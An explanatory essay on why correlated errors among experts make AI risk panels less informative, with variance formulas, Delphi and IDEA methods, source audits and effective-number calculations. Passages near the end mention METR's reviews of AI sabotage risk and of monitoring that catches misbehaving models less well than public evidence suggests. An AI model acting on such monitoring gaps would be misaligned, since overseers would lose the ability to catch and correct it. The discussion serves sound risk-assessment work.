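# Correlated Experts and Shared Information in AI Risk Panels

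## Why agreement among experts can be weak evidence

An AI risk panel is a group of experts who answer the same question about a danger from AI, so that an organiser can combine their answers into a single estimate. Research institutes convene these panels, and AI developers and regulators can draw on the results, because usually nobody has measured the quantity of interest. A laboratory can count how many hacking exercises a model solves, but not the crimes people would commit with the model's help after its release. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, say they turn to experts because data on realised harm are scarce, and note that the nuclear power industry does the same.

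Panel members rarely form their views independently. They may work for the same few laboratories, belong to the same research community and read the same evaluation reports. Ten experts who agree may therefore provide ten pieces of evidence or little more than one, and readers cannot tell which from how similar the answers are.

### What panels are for

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of cybersecurity experts a typical question. Criminals have phished their way into a large company and are using a language model to create malware. What is the probability that they succeed in creating it, if a particular exercise is the hardest the model can solve? The exercises came from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that differ widely in difficulty. The organisers told all the experts that the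 probability without a model was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had supplied for another study. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

Questions about biological weapons often have the same conditional form. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert gave a probability of 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

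Direct tests settle parts of such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models raised novices' scores on computer-based biology tasks, often to expert level. But in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that in a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, novices with language models did no better than novices with only the internet. Estimating the probability of an attack from either result still requires judgement.

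That judgment matters most where a developer or a government has set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry as giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. No test score determines what counts as meaningful, and OpenAI says it consults subject-matter experts inside and outside the company.

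The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and the chapter lists expert panels as one way to gather information. Signatories also forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier, and for this they may use surveys and estimates produced with other developers. Sharing this work is a sensible way to save effort, but it also means that one figure can enter several companies' assessments.

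There is still no settled way to make such estimates well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the main regulatory frameworks largely leave the method undefined. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the developers' thresholds as ad hoc. For cybercrime, it proposes multiplying the number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success, using illustrative numbers for now that panel estimates and better data should replace. A panel's estimate would then be one factor in the product, so any error in it would change the total proportionally.

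### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation began developing the Delphi method in the 1950s. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gives it three features: members answer a questionnaire anonymously; the organiser sends them a controlled summary of the answers and asks again, over several rounds; and the group's answer is a statistic of the last round, such as the median. Anonymity is meant to keep dominant members from swaying the rest and to reduce the pressure to conform. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings and the written reasons, with names removed. Answers in a Delphi usually converge from round to round, as Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, but they do not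 necessarily converge on the truth. In Dalkey's later experiments, with students and almanac questions, feedback improved the group's answer more often than not. Sackman (1974), however, in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a method whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the question and gives a private estimate. For a quantity, this includes a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. The experts then compare and discuss their estimates with a facilitator to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but nobody asks them for a consensus. Each expert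 then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically. The malware workshop followed the protocol quickly, allowing seven and a half minutes per exercise for the first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for revision. Larger exercises run for weeks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single model of ransomware attacks required 50 estimates from each expert, each with its own uncertainty interval and rationale.

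### Why averaging works

Both procedures end in arithmetic, usually a mean or a median, and the case for the arithmetic rests on an assumption about the experts' mistakes. Let θ be the true answer and let expert i answer xᵢ = θ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is that expert's error. (Where the question asks for a probability, θ is the frequency that a large enough trial would find.) The mean of n answers misses the truth by the mean of the n errors. Suppose that each error has an expected value of zero and variance σ², and that the errors are uncorrelated. The variance of their sum is then nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

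Var(mean error) = σ²/n.

If individual experts' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of ten experts' estimates has an error with a standard deviation of 15/√10, or about 4.7 points, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel.

In *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues attribute to the statistician Francis Galton the idea that a crowd's judgments must be largely unbiased and independent for the crowd to be wise. They show that even when these conditions aren't met, the crowd's average nearly always has a lower expected squared error than the judgment of one randomly chosen member. But the average can still be badly wrong, and Dalkey had already remarked that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

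Independence has an exact meaning here. Experts are independent if, once the truth is fixed, one expert's error carries no information about another's:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ).

The definition requires the experts' answers to be independent only once the truth is fixed. It allows the answers of competent experts to depend on one another through their shared dependence on θ. Colleagues who share an office can still satisfy the definition, provided their errors are unrelated. Two people who have never met violate it if both took their figure from the same source.

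Agreement among independent experts is strong evidence because the formula multiplies the odds once for each expert. Suppose experts are asked whether a model has crossed a threshold, and each is twice as likely to say yes if it has as if it has not. Ten independent yes answers multiply the odds that it has by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of the experts merely repeat the tenth, the ten answers together only double the odds.

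The same loss can occur with numerical answers. In an invented case, ten experts estimate the share of novices who could complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help. The true share is 10%, but all ten experts have read an evaluation report that put it at 40% because its scorers counted half-finished work as success. If the experts repeat that figure, the panel's mean is 40% and its spread is zero, which looks like certainty. Suppose instead that each adjusts the figure a little, so that the answers run evenly from 32% to 48%. The answers now look independent, but their mean is still 40%. The usual standard error (the standard deviation of the answers divided by √10) is about 1.7 percentage points, while the actual error is 30 points. Adding ten more experts who had read the report would shrink the standard error further without changing the mean.

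### Correlated answers and correlated errors

It would be a mistake to conclude that agreement is suspicious. Two excellent experts agree because both are right. The distinction that matters is between judgment correlation, which is how closely two experts' answers move together over many questions, and error correlation, written ρ, which is how closely their errors do. If the truth varies from question to question with variance τ², and both experts have errors of variance σ² that are unrelated to the truth, then

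judgment correlation = (τ² + ρσ²) / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose the true answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Two careful experts whose errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and have a standard deviation of 4 points will show a judgment correlation of 0.96. Two poor experts whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, and who rely so heavily on the same sources that their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.9, will show 0.95. Nobody could tell the pairs apart from their answers alone, although averaging halves the error variance of the careful pair and barely reduces that of the poor pair. To tell them apart, the organisers need calibration questions, whose answers they already know or will soon know.

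Agreement between whole panels can be misread in the same way. Dalkey drew pairs of groups at random from one pool of respondents and found that the larger the groups were, the more closely their medians correlated over twenty questions. He called this reliability and likened it to the reproducibility of an experiment. But two large samples from one pool will agree on whatever the pool believes, including its errors, so a second panel from the same community is a weak check on the first.

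Experts given the same material can still disagree. The organisers of the malware workshop split the experts into two groups, separated colleagues from the same organisation, and gave both groups the same data. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the two groups' estimates still differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Only seven experts answered every question, so chance could explain much of the gap, as could the groups' separate discussions. Even so, the gap shows that a list of the documents a panel received is not enough to determine how dependent its experts' estimates are on one another.

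### Three kinds of error

Expert i's error on question q can be split into three parts:

e = b + c_q + r_iq.

The last part, r, is random error, which belongs to one expert on one question. It arises, for example, when a member misreads the question, as two did in the malware workshop. The middle part, c, is an error the whole panel shares but that changes from question to question, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The flawed report causes this kind of error if it is relevant to only one question. The constant b is shared bias, an error in the same direction on every question. It could arise if every evaluation the panel relies on counted half-finished work as success, or if the organisers recruited mainly people who were already worried.

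Averaging over n experts divides the variance of r by n but does not reduce b or c. Error from c makes the experts' errors rise and fall together, which raises ρ. The organiser can use ρ to calculate the effective number of experts, which is the number of independent, equally accurate experts whose average would be as precise as the panel's. Constant bias does not affect ρ, because a correlation measures movement around each expert's own average error. A panel can therefore have ρ = 0 and still be 20 points too high on every question. If the bias really is constant, the organiser can estimate it from the average error on calibration questions and subtract it. The organiser cannot subtract c in advance, because its size and sign on the next question are unknown.

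Published confidence intervals do not account for bias that experts share. The panel of Saeri and colleagues gave a mean probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophic harm within five years on a business-as-usual course, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval reflects how much the members' answers varied, so it would be just as narrow if every member had answered five points too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned about AI than other experts.

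Forecasts of a biological laboratory trial show how experts can disagree and still share an error. Before the results were in, 77 people predicted what share of novices with access to language models would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 27%, and the result was 5.2%. The median was 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), with biosecurity experts in between. Every group's median was too high, so recruiting more people of the same kinds would not have brought the average down to the correct figure. The disagreement between groups would still have reassured an organiser looking for groupthink.

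The forecasters in the laboratory trial overestimated AI, but the experts and forecasters in the epidemic study underestimated it. Most of those in the epidemic study expected that AI would not match the best team on the virology test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025. Two questions put to two panels are weak evidence, and taking a written test differs from handling cells. Still, the reversal fits an error that changes with the question better than a constant bias, and lowering forecasts of AI's ability by a fixed amount based on the laboratory trial would have made the virology forecast worse.

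## Tracing what the panel members share

An organiser can often find out in advance where a panel's shared errors would come from. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) starts from causes that earlier writers had listed: experts in one field see much the same data, learn the same methods, and hear one another's opinions in reports and discussions. Members of an AI risk panel may also share an employer or funder, and all of them decided that AI risk was worth their time.

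### Routes to dependence

The most direct link between panel members is common data. A developer that releases a new model usually publishes a system card, which describes the model and gives its test results, and a few outside evaluators may add reports. In March 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and listed the public evidence behind the review: Anthropic's report, the system card, outside research and METR's own tests. Any other expert who took up the question that spring would have started from nearly the same list, plus METR's review. A mistake in the system card could therefore reach a panel member twice, once directly and once through METR.

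Panel members with different employers can still share information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contributors from the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Berkeley, the evaluator Apollo Research and the Carnegie Endowment, among many others. If an organiser recruited one contributor from each of these five institutions, all five panel members would have worked on the same document.

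Experts with different data can still process them in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tracked the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index and put their growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news article on the assessment, other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Two analysts whose training led them to the same choice would agree closely, while a colleague used to a different method might get little more than half their figure.

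Training can also make experts reliable or unreliable together. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) uses a model by Bovens and Hartmann in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Suppose each expert has a 70% chance of being reliable. An expert then says yes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the right answer is yes, and 0.15 if it is no, so one yes multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Three independent experts who all say yes multiply those odds by (0.85/0.15)³, or about 182.

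If all three experts come from one school, and its quality alone determines whether they are all reliable or all guessing, three yes answers have a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.7375 if yes is right and 0.0375 if it is wrong. That multiplies the odds by only about 20, even assuming that badly taught experts guess independently. If the school instead taught all three the same mistake, their answers would count as one, and the multiplier would fall back to 5.7. In experiments by Madsen and colleagues, lay people trusted sources less after learning that they shared a poor school. Readers of a panel's results may be able to make a similar adjustment, but only if they know about the school.

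Panel members who share an employer usually share data and methods too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the acceleration study judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Because they had worked on the same assessment, a panel with four of them would gain much less than four independent opinions.

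Money may matter separately from access. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Some of that gap could be because companies sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising, so it is more an upper limit on the bias than a measure of it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study but accepted free use of the company's models. A panel organiser would want to record both facts.

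People can copy an estimate without acting in bad faith. Within five days of METR's publication, both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa had repeated its central estimate. Someone who read all three pieces would have seen the figure "about twice" three times and might well remember it as a shared finding, although only METR had estimated anything. People also pick up opinions in conversation. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. SE Gyges concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic. The disclosure supports the weaker claim that METR's staff and AI company employees can easily pick up opinions from each other. It does not establish that anyone adopted a conclusion without checking it.

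People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Someone who expects AI to be catastrophic has a strong reason to study AI risk, while someone who finds the idea silly will probably study something else and ignore the survey invitation. Saeri and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own panel. Goldman describes a related problem, in which a research community that competes for funds habitually overstates the strength of its evidence. Outsiders struggle to detect this because the people they would ask belong to the community. No one knows how much self-selection shifts estimates of AI risk. It most likely produces a shared bias, which an organiser who looks only at correlations will miss.

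### From correlated reports to correlated experts

Broomell and Budescu built a model that shows how much each of these causes contributes. It treats an expert's answer as a weighted sum of cues plus noise, where a cue is any piece of information the expert uses, such as a benchmark score or an evaluator's report. With N cues s₁ to s_N, expert j answers

xⱼ = w₁ⱼs₁ + w₂ⱼs₂ + … + w_Nⱼs_N + uⱼ.

The weights w are zero or positive and add up to one. The noise u covers misreadings and inconsistency, and one expert's noise is unrelated to another's. Every expert has access to all the cues and gives a weight of zero to any they ignore.

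The correlation between two experts follows in three steps. The variance of an answer is the variance of its weighted sum plus the variance of the noise. The covariance of two answers comes only from the two weighted sums, since the noise is unrelated. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation. To keep the result readable, suppose that every cue has a variance of 1, that every pair of cues correlates at κ, and that the two experts are equally noisy and spread their weights equally widely. Then

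correlation of answers = [κ + (1 − κ)A] / {[κ + (1 − κ)B](1 + δ)}.

Here A measures how much the two experts' weights overlap, and is the sum of the products of their weights on each cue. B measures how much an expert concentrates on a few cues, and is the sum of that expert's squared weights. The last term, δ, is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weighted sum.

Two experts without noise might each average two reports and have no report in common. Each then gives a weight of ½ to two reports and zero to the others, so A = 0, B = ¼ + ¼ = ½, and δ = 0. The formula reduces to 2κ/(1 + κ). If all the reports correlate at 0.5, the experts correlate at 1/1.5, or 0.67, even though they have read none of the same reports. If the reports correlate at 0.1, the experts correlate at 0.2/1.1, or 0.18.

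If the two experts share one of their two reports, A rises to ¼. Their correlation then rises from 0.18 to 0.59 when the reports correlate at 0.1, and from 0.67 to 0.83 when the reports correlate at 0.5. Giving the experts different reports therefore reduces their correlation a good deal when the reports have separate origins, but much less when the reports all summarise the same tests.

Reading more reports makes the experts' estimates more correlated, even if no two experts read the same report. If each expert averages ten reports, the correlation between their averages is 0.53 when the reports correlate at 0.1, and 0.91 when they correlate at 0.5. Each average is more accurate than a single report because the peculiarities of individual reports cancel, but what remains is mostly what all the reports share.

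These correlations are between answers, but the same arithmetic applies to errors. If each report equals the truth plus an error, and the weights add up to one, then an expert's error is an average of the reports' errors with the same weights. So if the reports' errors correlate at 0.5, the errors of the two experts in the first example have a correlation ρ of 0.67. The calculation doesn't cover constant bias, because Broomell and Budescu assume unbiased judges.

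As κ approaches 1, both square brackets in the formula approach 1 and the weights stop mattering. This helps explain Broomell and Budescu's main finding. When they compared how fast the correlation between judges changes with each ingredient, the correlation between cues had the largest effect over most of the possible range, increasingly so as the number of cues grew. They then simulated four groups of 1,000 experts, each group with its own rule for weighting eight cues that correlated at 0.5. The experts agreed on which four cues mattered most but ranked them differently. Differences in weighting had little effect on how closely the answers correlated.

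More cues and more similar weights also raise the correlation, while noise and heavy reliance on a few cues lower it. Nobody would recruit erratic experts to lower the correlation, as Broomell and Budescu point out, so the useful advice is to look for people who draw on different cues. They derive their ranking of causes from equations, assuming that all pairs of cues correlate equally, so it does not establish that cue correlation is the largest cause in any particular panel.

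### Baseball players and other evidence

To test the model, Broomell and Budescu recruited 16 self-described baseball experts from fantasy leagues, in which participants manage imaginary teams of real players. They divided the experts at random into four groups and asked them to estimate the value of 40 players from a few statistics, with the names removed so that nobody could draw on other knowledge. A few days later the experts rated a second set of 40 players, half of them repeated from the first. Broomell and Budescu used the differences between the two ratings of the same player to measure how noisy each expert's judgments were, and a regression to estimate how much weight each expert had given to each statistic.

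| Statistics the group received | Average correlation between the statistics | Predicted correlation between judges | Observed correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on batters | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Four on batters | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Four on batters | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Five on pitchers | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The predictions ranked the groups correctly and were off by at most 0.08. The groups with the highest and lowest correlations between statistics also had the highest and lowest correlations between judges. But in the two middle groups, judges whose statistics correlated at 0.49 agreed more closely than judges whose statistics correlated at 0.61, so weights and noise must have outweighed the difference in cue correlation. The groups were tiny, with 25 pairs of judges in all. Broomell and Budescu had also estimated the weights and noise from the judges' own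 ratings, so the test confirms that the formula can reconstruct agreement when the judges' habits have already been measured. An organiser who has only a list of what the members read could not expect to predict their correlation so well.

Broomell and Budescu collected correlations between working experts' judgments from earlier research. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. None of these studies concerns AI, and all the correlations are between the experts' judgments, not between their errors.

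The baseball data allow a rough check on whether accuracy explains the agreement. The average judge's estimates correlated at 0.66 with the players' actual value. If two such judges had only the truth in common, their estimates would correlate at about 0.66², or 0.44. The observed correlations, from 0.61 to 0.88, are well above that, so the excess must come from something other than accuracy. Broomell and Budescu, using another calculation, also find only weak support for the idea that experts correlate highly just because they are accurate.

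### When a second opinion adds nothing

The model covers numerical estimates. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold, philosophers have argued over when agreement from one more expert should change anyone's mind. Goldman begins with a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand disciples are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each disciple is right exactly as often as the guru.

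The proof uses Bayes' rule. Suppose expert X says that the threshold has been crossed, and then expert Y says so too. Together they multiply the odds by

If panel members X and Y both answer yes, the likelihood ratio for "crossed" over "not crossed" is P(X yes | crossed) / P(X yes | not crossed) × P(Y yes | X yes, crossed) / P(Y yes | X yes, not crossed). The second ratio measures how much evidence Y's answer adds once X's is known.

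The first fraction is the value of X's opinion alone. A disciple always agrees with X, so the second fraction is 1/1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman extends the result to people who agree only some of the time. If Y agrees with X in 80% of cases both when X is right and when X is wrong, the fraction is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

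If X's yes doubles the odds that the threshold has been crossed, agreement from a colleague, Y, can double them again. This happens if Y reruns part of the analysis and would agree 80% of the time if the threshold had been crossed but only 40% of the time if it had not. Y's agreement can be just as informative if Y works separately from X, with other experiments, or starts from X's reasons, looks for objections that X never considered, and finds that they fail.

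The philosopher John Pollock suggested that, without evidence to the contrary, a layperson may treat experts' opinions as independent of one another. Goldman rejects this default because people in the same intellectual field so often take their views from the same third person. His objection is especially strong for AI risk, where a few evaluators supply much of the evidence. An organiser who wants to count panel members' opinions separately should therefore have a reason for doing so.

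In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that laypeople who simply count experts will often go wrong, but rejects the general principle that an opinion adds nothing if it isn't independent. Coady holds that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption and that the guru example and others like it are unconvincing.

Lackey's 2013 objection concerns how a person comes to depend on someone else. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates it with a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If the copier first checks the answer, the agreement is some evidence for it, because a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If the copier checks only that the classmate is good at logic, the agreement is still some evidence that the classmate can be trusted. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. A copier who parrots the answer without thinking adds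 nothing, but Lackey attributes this to the copier's irrationality and sees no need for a rule about dependence.

Goldman's second fraction resolves most of this disagreement for someone who convenes a panel. People who check an answer, or vet its author, are more likely to agree with it when it is right than when it is wrong, which raises the fraction above 1. Lackey and Goldman still disagree about people who think carefully and yet add nothing, and here Barnett has a good counterexample to Lackey. Two methods of telling a chick's sex are each right 90% of the time. One person uses the first method and says female. Millions use the second correctly and say male. All of them are rational and equally reliable, yet an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions have contributed only one reading of one method.

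Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if anyone who had heard the first opinion could have predicted it with certainty. When twenty experts all apply the same cut-off to the same benchmark score, the other nineteen opinions therefore add nothing to the first, however careful each expert is. An organiser can check for this by asking each member what result would have led them to disagree with the report they relied on. If a member has no answer, the organiser has little reason to count that opinion as additional evidence.

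### What every reader of a public version misses

Panel members cannot make up for evidence that none of them has seen by reasoning independently. Anthropic prepared an internal version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) and a public version with some material removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version to write METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

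Ten experts who had read only the public version would all lack the examples, and they would probably all overestimate how often that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. A better mix of employers would not help, and discussion would not bring up the examples, since no member would know of them.

The report's treatment of automated research changed in a similar way. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Both versions are consistent with a number slightly under two, but someone with only the public version could easily have settled on 1.5. METR had the private version and much other internal data for its *Review of the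 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outside reviews reduce some of this damage but create new dependencies. In its separate study of acceleration, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Panel members who read the study have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, so they will share any mistake it made. METR in turn depends on Anthropic for access to evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

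### The source audit

An organiser can collect most of this in a single table, with a row for each expert and a column for each source, and should fill it in before anyone gives an estimate. Once members have given a number, they may recall their sources in a way that fits it, and organisers may search hardest for common sources behind the answers they dislike. Doing this early also leaves time to obtain a missing document.

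The evidence list in METR's March review is a good example to follow. METR separated public from non-public evidence and noted that Anthropic had supplied five passages missing from the public text. It also listed measurements it had not made for the review but which had shaped its impression of the model. Panel members will also have background impressions, and a form that covers only what they read for this question will miss them.

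The organiser asks each member which documents they rely on, in which version, and whether they helped to write any of them. Each document then needs tracing to its origin: a news article about METR's study goes in METR's column, and a review that only reinterprets a developer's figures goes under the developer's report as well. Further columns record methods, employer, funder, and the people with whom the member has discussed the question. Members who have signed confidentiality agreements can state that they hold private information without revealing it. An invented panel of five might look like this:

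| Expert | Developer's risk report | Evaluator's review | Own evidence | Main method | Employer | Main funder | Has discussed the question with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public version | Read | None | Benchmark trend | University 1 | Foundation 1 | B |
| B | Public version | Read | None | Benchmark trend | University 2 | Foundation 1 | A |
| C | Full version | Wrote it | Unpublished tests | Benchmark trend | Evaluator | Foundation 2 | D |
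| D | Full version | Read | Internal incident logs | Review of incidents | Developer | Developer | C |
| E | Not read | Not read | Laboratory trial | Controlled experiment | Institute | Government | Nobody |

The table shows that A and B share the same documents, method and funder, and they have already discussed the question. A list of affiliations would make them look independent because they work at different universities. C wrote the review that A and B read, so if all three give similar answers, C's analysis may account for most of the agreement. C and D have both seen what the public version leaves out and could correct A and B on it, but both depend on the developer having put everything relevant into the full version. E has no visible link to the others, but E's trial may have little bearing on the question, and E may know less about this model.

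The entries record only opportunities for dependence, because members who share a source can still reach different answers, as the malware workshop showed. The organiser can ask each member to mark the two or three sources that most influenced their judgement, which gives a rough version of the weights in Broomell and Budescu's model. Blank columns matter as much as full ones. If nobody on the panel has seen the full version of the developer's report, the organiser can ask the developer to give at least one member access or, failing that, to describe what it removed, while members still have time to use the answer.

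## Calculating how many independent experts a panel is worth

A source audit shows where members' errors could overlap, but not how much precision the panel loses as a result. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on that number tend to be "remarkably low". In the simplest case, the equivalent number of independent experts depends only on the number of experts on the panel, n, and the correlation between their errors, ρ. Organisers have to estimate ρ, usually from calibration questions. The worked examples here use invented values.

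### The variance of a mean when errors are correlated

For independent experts, the variance of the summed errors is just n variances added together. Correlation adds further terms. Squaring the sum of n errors produces n squared errors and n(n − 1) products of two different experts' errors. If the errors have an expected value of zero, each square has an expected value of σ² and each product has an expected value of ρσ². Therefore

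Var(sum of errors) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by n², as for independent experts, leaves

Var(mean error) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The mean of m independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For the ten experts whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, ρ = 0.3 gives an effective number of 10/3.7, or 2.7. The standard deviation of the average's error is then 9.1 points, up from 4.7 if their errors were independent.

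| Experts on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 5.71 | 2.79 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 8.47 | 3.18 | 1.96 |
| Upper limit | 10.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

However large a panel is, it is worth fewer than 1/ρ independent experts. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which is below 1/ρ because (1 − ρ)/n is always positive. The limit comes from c, the part of the error that the whole panel shares on a given question. If there is no constant bias, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from c. With individual errors of 15 points and ρ = 0.3, the average of a million experts would still have a standard error of 8.2 points.

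The table also shows that an organiser who assumes a ρ of 0.1 when the true value is 0.3 will credit a twelve-person panel with about twice the evidence it provides. If ρ is negative, the formula gives more than n, because one expert's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. A negative ρ is unlikely among people who read the same reports.

Clemen and Winkler derived the formula differently. By Broomell and Budescu's account, they calculated how uncertain a decision maker remains about the truth after consulting the experts, then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty. The two derivations agree because, when all the experts are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, no set of weights does better than the simple average.

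Economic forecasters have a long enough record to measure this ceiling in practice. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. They repeatedly drew random groups of forecasters, averaged each group's errors, and measured how the squared error fell as the groups grew. They estimated ρ at 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked. For growth in the nearest quarter they studied, five forecasters were worth about 1.19 independent ones and fifteen were worth 1.23. For inflation, the figures were 1.51 and 1.64. They conclude that five to ten forecasters provide most of the gains.

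Those correlations are probably too high to carry over to a panel on AI risk. Part of a growth forecaster's error comes from events nobody could have foreseen, such as a sudden recession, which makes every forecast too high at once. When a panel estimates a frequency, such as the share of attacks that succeed, its error does not include the luck of a single outcome.

### Panels made up of groups

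In a real panel, some pairs of experts will be more correlated than others. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still holds for a simple average if ρ is the average covariance over all pairs of experts divided by the average variance. When the experts are equally accurate, that ratio is the average correlation, which an organiser can find by counting pairs.

Suppose a panel has twelve experts, four from each of three groups, where a group might be the staff of one laboratory and its close collaborators. Suppose also that the experts' errors correlate at 0.5 within a group and 0.1 between groups. Of the 66 pairs of experts, 18 are within a group and 48 between groups, so the average correlation is (18 × 0.5 + 48 × 0.1)/66, or about 0.21.

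| Panel | Pairs inside a group | Pairs between groups | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve from one group | 66 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| Ten from one group, one from each of two others | 45 | 21 | 0.37 | 2.35 |
| One from each of three groups | 0 | 3 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| Four from each of three groups | 18 | 48 | 0.21 | 3.64 |

Three experts from three groups are worth more than twelve from one group, and more than the lopsided panel of twelve, which contains all three groups. Sending home nine of the ten colleagues on the lopsided panel would therefore improve the simple average, because those nine mainly add weight to their group's shared error. Removing experts cannot improve the average when all pairs are equally correlated, because each extra expert then helps a little.

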